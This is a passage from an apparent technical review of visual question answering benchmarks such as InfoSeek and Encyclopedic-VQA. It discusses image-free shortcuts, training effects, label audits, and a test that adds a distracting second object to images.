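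Ma and colleagues also cite the 5% score without images as evidence that VC-VQA is truly multimodal. That score does rule out language priors, but InfoSeek passes the same test, since PaLM scored 4.3% on it without images. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised the average only to 11%, compared with 43% with the images. But a small model wrote the descriptions, and a description that doesn't name the person in the picture doesn't help much in finding out where they were born.

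### The same complaint about search agents

Newer benchmarks test agents that search the web in several rounds, and researchers have criticized many of them for the same reason. In *VisBrowse-Bench*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that once the image has given an agent a name or caption, the rest of the task is ordinary text browsing. Each of their 169 questions needs at least two pieces of visual evidence. Even so, text search raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 23.7% to 38.5%, and adding image tools raised it only to 40.2%. The small further gain may mean that text contains most of what the questions need, or that the model uses image tools badly.

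*VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) makes the more serious claim that agents can solve some tasks without looking at the image. One published question asks when in April 2025 visitors could tour Coast Guard and Navy ships "in this area". An agent can find the event from the date and the ships, without the picture of the area. A model can answer other questions from facts it has memorised.

He and colleagues don't estimate how common such questions are in published benchmarks. While writing their own, they gave a model each draft question without its image, and the model found a shortcut in 27.1% of them. Because those drafts were machine-written, the figure is weak evidence about other benchmarks. After the drafts were rewritten and filtered, accuracy without the images was 2.7%.

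In *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report how Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on existing benchmarks without search after they replaced each image with a caption written by a large vision-language model. VDR-Bench is their own benchmark.

| Benchmark | With the image | With a caption | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-VL | 43.1 | 38.1 | 88% |
| SimpleVQA | 69.7 | 54.0 | 77% |
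| LiveVQA | 60.3 | 46.3 | 77% |
| MMSearch | 39.8 | 28.1 | 71% |
| FVQA | 60.7 | 37.3 | 61% |
| VDR-Bench | 8.2 | 4.6 | 56% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that models can often bypass the visual evidence. The results don't quite show that, because a caption can contain the entity's name. When it does, the captioning model has already recognized the entity, and the test shows only that a few sentences can replace the picture. This supports the complaint that images serve mainly to identify things, but not the stronger claim that they are unnecessary.

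MM-BrowseComp, from 2025, was an early benchmark designed, according to *VSearcher* (2026), to prevent text-only solutions. Only 122 of its 224 handwritten questions come with an image, so for the rest an agent has to find any visual evidence while browsing. Zhang and colleagues object that some of the key evidence is in videos or special files that search tools can't open.

In *VisSearch-Bench*, published in November 2026, Wu, Nie and colleagues caution that a task with more image searches isn't necessarily more visual, since each search may only identify another thing. Many of their 204 tasks require comparing images. For example, an agent might have to list every work in a catalogue, look at a picture of each, and keep those that meet a visual condition. The best of 16 models fully solved 26.5% of the tasks.

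He et al. ran the most direct test of whether an agent can discard the image. They designed VistaHop's 600 tasks to require repeated looks at the picture, then tested one agent, SenseNova-MARS-32B, under three conditions. It solved 26.3% of the tasks when it could zoom in on parts of the image throughout, and about 18% when it saw the whole image once and could not return to it. When it first listed everything relevant in the picture, with names and positions, and then continued without the image, it solved about 22%, or 84% of its best score, even though the benchmark was designed to prevent this approach from working.

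### Do the two complaints conflict?

A benchmark can measure recognition more than knowledge and still neglect vision. The first depends on whether recognition or knowledge limits the score more, and the second depends on how many different visual skills the questions require.

*WikiSeeker* reports that using the image to improve the search raised the InfoSeek score by 11.8 points, while showing it to the model that answers the question made almost no difference. The image was therefore useful almost entirely for identifying the entity. VQAv2 questions, by contrast, cover colours, counts, positions and actions, but rarely ask a model to name a specific entity.

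The complaints would conflict only if "neglects vision" meant that models didn't need the images. That is true of the question about the ships, but not of InfoSeek, where scores without images are very low. (Most InfoSeek questions don't require a model to choose between several things in a picture either, which is why a test that adds a second object to the images, covered in the next section, is informative.)

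The complaints do call for different remedies. Adding hops to an InfoSeek question tests more knowledge but makes even more of the task textual, while asking about details in the picture tests more vision without adding facts to look up. Either change would extend what InfoSeek tests, since a model could in principle get a perfect score without being able to count a church's windows or say where its architect was born.

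## How do labels, wording and training data change what a model appears able to do?

Labels, wording and training data can all change a score by several points, even when the model recognises and knows as much as before. PaLI-X scored almost nothing on InfoSeek until researchers trained it on similar questions. It then reached 22.1%, although the training examples did not contain the facts tested. IBA, a system that searches Wikipedia, gained 8 points when auditors clarified InfoSeek's questions and corrected some of the benchmark's answers.

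### Can training on VQAv2 make answers vaguer?

Before training on InfoSeek, InstructBLIP scored 7.4% on it, lower than the 11.3% scored by BLIP2, the model it was built from. InstructBLIP's answers were also often vaguer. The extra training that turned BLIP2 into InstructBLIP covered 26 datasets, including VQAv2 and OK-VQA, and the InstructBLIP paper had reported that this training improved results on unfamiliar tasks.

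In one example from Chen and colleagues, the question was which body of water a mountain was next to. BLIP2 correctly answered "lake como" and InstructBLIP answered "lake". (On the bridge question, where InstructBLIP answered "architect", BLIP2 answered "john nash". The designer was Thomas Telford, so being vague cost InstructBLIP nothing there.)

Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra training caused this, because the answers in VQAv2 and OK-VQA are mostly short, common words. A model trained on them may learn that a general answer like "lake" is usually good enough. They didn't test this by retraining InstructBLIP without those two datasets, and others among the 26 could have had the same effect.

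The damage to InstructBLIP was easy to undo. After both models trained on roughly 6,400 InfoSeek examples, BLIP2 scored 13.9% and InstructBLIP 13.7%. That is far too little training to teach a model thousands of new facts, so InstructBLIP had probably kept its specific knowledge but wasn't using it.

Models still lose points for vague answers on newer tests, including those graded by a language model. Min and colleagues told their grading model to reject any answer less specific than the reference answer but to accept a more specific one.

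When Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, asked InstructBLIP whether a picture was unusual and told it to explain in detail, it answered only "yes". They blame training prompts that didn't indicate how long an answer should be, and the decision to leave InstructBLIP's language model unchanged during the extra training. For their own model, LLaVA, they added VQAv2 to the training data, then added an instruction to the VQA questions asking for a single word or phrase.

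| LLaVA's training | MME (yes/no questions about perception) | MM-Vet (visual conversation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| With VQAv2 | 1,197.0 | 27.7 |
| With VQAv2 and the instruction | 1,323.8 | 26.3 |

The MME score rose by 64%, while the conversation score hardly changed. The original LLaVA was trained on few yes/no questions and tended to answer "yes" to all of them, so much of the MME gain may have come from learning to answer "no". The MME score alone could therefore overstate how much VQAv2 improved the model's visual recognition.

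Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, tested recognition without penalising vague answers. Models chose from five specific names for each picture in four labelled collections (flowers, pets, food and a broad range of objects). In this format, the quality of the question-and-answer data used in training made little difference. That fits the idea that InstructBLIP's training changed how it answered more than what it could recognise, though the experiments used LLaVA-style models, not InstructBLIP.

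Other parts of the training mattered more. Most developers train a model first on captioned images and then on questions. Training the language model during the caption stage, as well as the module that connects it to the vision network, raised recognition scores by 5.5 points without lowering scores on general VQA benchmarks.

Those general benchmarks would not have revealed the improvement. The models CogVLM and LLaVA-NeXT-13B both averaged about 48% on eight of them, but CogVLM chose the right name for 77.3% of the pictures and LLaVA-NeXT for 58.1%. Another model, Molmo, scored 68.4% on the pictures, while its vision network, tested separately, scored 86.7%, so the network could tell apart many things that the complete model could not name correctly, even from a list.

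### Why a score near zero need not mean ignorance

Before training on InfoSeek, both PaLI models scored close to zero on it, far below BLIP2. After training, both scored higher than BLIP2.

PaLI-X needed only about 100,000 examples for this, roughly a ninth of the training set. Since those examples did not include the facts in the test, Chen and colleagues conclude that the training brought out knowledge PaLI-X had already stored.

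Learning which answers are common can explain only a little of the gain, since always giving the most common answer for questions with the same opening words scores 3.2%. Learning to use visual clues may explain more, as it may have for BLIP2 and the fortress of Amberd. But PaLI-X probably couldn't have reached 22% without drawing on much stored knowledge.

The PaLI models probably scored so badly at first because they gave the wrong kind of answer. Their language models, unlike BLIP2's, had not been trained to follow instructions. Supplying the entity's name might not have exposed the problem, because a model that doesn't give a usable answer about "this building" may not give one about Dominus Flevit either. A closed-book score is therefore best read as a minimum for what the model has stored.

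How researchers ask for a name also affects how well a model appears to recognize entities. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ground Then Rank*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the entity in the picture for 790 InfoSeek questions, and the model got 45.8% right. When they gave it a list of names found by an image search, it picked the right one 73.2% of the time. On Encyclopedic-VQA, a list raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 23.4% to 58.0%.

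The researchers compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. But the list also made the task easier by cutting 100,000 possible articles to 20. For Qwen, the prompt also included a score for how closely each candidate's picture matched. The gain therefore reflects both the model's recall and the search results.

Their system, IBA (short for "identify before answer"), builds on this result. It has Qwen pick three of the 20 names, ranks the sections of those three articles by how well they match the question, and passes the best section to a language model. None of its parts was trained on InfoSeek.

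### An audit of the reference answers

In July 2026, some of the researchers behind IBA published an audit of InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA. They checked whether the articles in each knowledge base supported the reference answers, and whether each question had only one reasonable answer. A first pass found these problems:

| Problem | InfoSeek | Encyclopedic-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base doesn't support the answer | about 22% | about 1% |
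| Question is ambiguous | 47% | 59% |

Many of InfoSeek's answers are unsupported because the answers to its template-generated questions come from Wikidata, while systems look for evidence in Wikipedia. Volunteers edit the two sites separately, and their facts don't always match. For one question, the reference answer is a range of 112 to 158 days, calculated from Wikidata's figure of 135 ± 23, but the Wikipedia article gives 131 days.

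Encyclopedic-VQA mostly avoids the problem because its answers come from the articles. Mensink and colleagues had workers answer template questions from an article and discarded any question that the article didn't answer.

The 22% is surprising because Chen and colleagues had already removed questions whose answers weren't in the entity's article. They checked 200 of the remaining questions by hand and found the answer in the article for 97% of them.

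Part of the disagreement may come from using different copies of Wikipedia. Yan and Xie (2024) report in *EchoSight* that InfoSeek's knowledge base had not been released, so they built a substitute from 100,000 articles in Encyclopedic-VQA's knowledge base. Those articles date from August 2022, while InfoSeek's Wikidata answers date from October 2022. Many later researchers, including the auditors, have used the substitute. *QKVQA* (2026) lists 71,335 validation questions for it, about 2,300 fewer than the original validation set.

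The two checks also used different standards. Chen and colleagues searched each article for the answer, with some leeway for dates and numbers. The auditors used a stricter standard, requiring the article to support the answer to that particular question. They treated 131 days as contradicting the range of 112 to 158, but InfoSeek's scoring rule would accept 131 because it falls inside the range.

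So the 22% applies to InfoSeek as researchers now use it, and it probably overstates the errors in the original dataset. It also can't explain much of the 48% of Wikidata questions that FiD missed even with the right article, since FiD read the original articles. The mismatch doesn't affect the human-written questions, because people found those answers in Wikipedia. Experts judged 95% of a sample of 200 to be correct.

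### How the auditors repaired a question

One InfoSeek question is about the weight of the McLaren 12C, a sports car. The reference answer was 1,302 kg. The repair went like this:

1. **Look for the answer in the article.** The figure 1,302 wasn't there.
2. **Correct the answer or drop the question.** The article gave 1,301, so the auditors changed the answer. If it had given no weight at all, they would have dropped the question.
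3. **Make the question specific.** A car weighs more with fuel in it, so they specified the dry weight.
4. **Have people check a sample.** Two annotators answered 200 of the repaired InfoSeek questions using only the evidence, and their answers matched the reference 91.5% of the time on average.

Before the repair, EchoSight, Yan and Xie's system, did not rank the right section of the article first. Afterwards it did, and it answered 1,301. The added word "dry" must have mattered more than the corrected number, because InfoSeek accepts numbers within 10% of the reference, and 1,301 would also have been accepted before the repair.

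The auditors reworded 76% of the 1,924 InfoSeek questions in the final set and changed the answers to 39%. In Encyclopedic-VQA, they reworded 49% of the questions and changed the answers to 3%.

Language models did much of this checking. People reviewed only about a tenth of the result and found some remaining errors. One repaired question asks when the Nuremberg Palace of Justice officially opened. Its answer is 1916, but the article mentions only that construction ended that year.

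### What the repairs did to the scores

The auditors ran the same systems on the same questions before and after the repairs, so the questions they dropped don't affect the comparison.

| System | InfoSeek, before | InfoSeek, after | Encyclopedic-VQA, before | Encyclopedic-VQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PRF | 44.9 | 43.6 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3 | 38.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| IBA | 34.5 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 42.7 |
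| EchoSight | 30.9 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 40.9 |
| CoMEM | 24.3 | 23.5 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no search | 21.4 | 28.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, no search | 5.8 | 6.6 | 12.9 | 12.7 |

On InfoSeek, IBA went from 2.8 points behind ReflectiVA to 4.3 points ahead. Wiki-PRF's lead over IBA shrank from 10.4 points to 1.2 points, or about 23 questions. The auditors argue that the original questions could have led researchers to put effort into expensive training when choosing better evidence would have worked nearly as well.

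They have an interest in that conclusion, since the system that gained the most is their own. IBA also came out ahead on the unrepaired questions when Ma and colleagues, in *Ground Then Rank*, had a language model judge the text answers by meaning. It led ReflectiVA by 37.8% to 36.4%, probably because it had been giving many correct answers in words that exact matching didn't accept.

Training seems to explain which systems gained. IBA, EchoSight and Qwen, which were not trained on InfoSeek, gained between 6 and 8 points. Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting Multimodal LLMs with Self-Reflective Tokens for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering*, trained ReflectiVA on InfoSeek's training questions. Hong, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-based Visual Question Answer with Multimodal Processing, Retrieval and Filtering*, trained Wiki-PRF by rewarding it for matching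 the reference answers.

Both trained systems did better on numerical answers after the repairs but slightly worse on text answers, where Wiki-PRF fell from 45.3% to 42.3%. They had probably learned what the template questions meant and how InfoSeek words its answers, so clearer questions helped them less and changes to the answers could lower their scores. This explanation would also fit the results in *WikiSeeker*, where training helped the reader much more on InfoSeek than on Encyclopedic-VQA.

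The auditors reworded almost half the questions in Encyclopedic-VQA, but no score moved by more than 1.2 points. Many of the questions they considered ambiguous must have been clear enough in practice, or the more lenient scoring had already accepted the alternative answers.

The most useful result for separating recognition from knowledge concerns 664 InfoSeek questions for which EchoSight's top-ranked section came from the right entity's article:

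| What the auditors changed | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 353 | 60.1 | 75.1 |
| Question and answer | 241 | 34.0 | 45.2 |
| Answer only | 70 | 44.2 | 44.3 |

Overall, EchoSight's score on these questions rose from about 49% to 61%. It had found the right entity every time, so its failures looked like trouble finding or reading the fact, but nearly a quarter of them disappeared with better questions.

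In the accuracy formula, faulty questions and labels lower k, the chance of a correct answer after the entity has been recognised. They make a model seem to know less than it does. They also make recognition look less important, because a model that identifies the church gets no credit if the reference answer is wrong. When the best systems of 2026 find the right entity but are still marked wrong, some of those errors are probably faults in InfoSeek.

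### Did the questions become clearer or easier?

Rewording a question can also give part of the answer away. One Encyclopedic-VQA question was about an animal's mating period. The reference answer was "Spring", but the article also mentioned late April to June. The repaired question is which season the animal mates in. This removes the ambiguity but leaves only four possible answers.

Qwen2.5-VL gained 6.9 points on InfoSeek without search, almost as much as IBA gained with it, so better use of the articles can't explain Qwen's gain. Qwen may have learned the facts in training but misinterpreted the original questions, or the new wording may have made the answers easier to guess. Testing Qwen on the repaired questions without their images would help show which explanation is right.

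Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, found even larger effects from rewording. They collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites, and wrote an explicit version of each. On the explicit versions, GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Giving GPT-5 web search with the original wording added 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 points gained from rewording.

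But their rewrites also described what was in the picture. One person had asked whether there were any more of "those 3 baby dragons", and the new version named the video game (*Genshin Impact*) and the character who assigns the quest. That does some of the recognition for the model, so the gain doesn't come only from clearer language. The InfoSeek auditors tried to change as little as possible, so their smaller gains are better evidence about the effect of wording.

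### Adding a second object to the picture

Most InfoSeek photographs have one obvious subject, so a system can search with the whole image without working out which part the question is about. To remove this shortcut, the auditors put a second photograph next to the original in 1,604 examples.

For a question about Elk Lake, they added either another lake or a lizard. They added "on the right" to the question when there were two lakes, but left it unchanged with the lizard because there was only one lake.

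On the full repaired set, the first search put the right article at the top for 43.5% of questions. With a second object, this fell to 14.7% if the object was of the same kind and 20.4% if it was of a different kind. The auditors also tried a blank panel and a second copy of the original photograph, to see how much of the fall came from the new layout alone:

| Picture | Right article ranked first |
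|---|---|
| Original (the 1,604 examples) | 43.1 |
| Original shown twice | 36.9 |
| Original and a blank panel | 26.2 |
| Original and an object of another kind | 20.4 |
| Original and an object of the same kind | 14.7 |

A blank panel lowered the score by 17 points, which is 60% of the fall for objects of the same kind and 74% for the others. A second copy lowered it by only 6 points, or 22% and 27% respectively. The layout therefore accounts for between about a fifth and three quarters of the fall, depending on which control is the fairer comparison.

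Much of the rest was unavoidable, because the first search compares only pictures and doesn't use the question, so it can't single out the lake on the right as the subject. If it had picked one of the two objects at random and been as accurate as before, it would have been right about 21.6% of the time, close to the 20.4% for objects of different kinds. So the test mostly exposes a weakness in searching with the whole image, and it doesn't show that models can't recognise a lake beside a lizard.

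A system could avoid the problem by cropping the picture first. Wiki-PRF has a tool for that, but it used the tool 383 times on the original pictures and only 266 or 212 times when there were two objects. The auditors suggest that this is because its training rewarded correct answers but not finding the right entity.

The later stages of the systems didn't make up for the loss. When a second object of the same kind was present, the share of questions on which IBA ended up with the right entity fell from 45.1% to 21.7%, and its score fell from 40.1% to 21.4%, or about 0.8 points for each point of recognition lost. If the second object affected only recognition, k − g is about 0.80. This is well above IBA's recognition rate of 0.45, so its score on the repaired questions depends more on recognition than on the later stages. The same calculation for EchoSight gives 0.72, compared with 0.56 when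 estimated from its scores on the unrepaired questions.

These scores can be compared only with one another. Wiki-PRF answered 52.9% of the number questions correctly on the repaired set, but only 1.6% in this test with the original pictures, so the auditors must have scored numbers differently in the two tests.

Some of the new pictures are also unclear to people. Two annotators answered 86.0% of a sample correctly when the second object was of the same kind and 89.5% when it was not. They could see the evidence about the right entity, which may have told them which object the question meant. In one picture, the auditors had paired a fern with a mountain, but the mountain had trees on it, so "this plant" could have meant the fern or the trees.

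A few of the faults were in InfoSeek from the start. One photograph of 30 St Mary Axe, a London skyscraper, shows several buildings, but the question asks who occupies "this building". Another question, about the Musée Bolo, asks which country a building is in, but its photograph shows a computer from the museum's collection.
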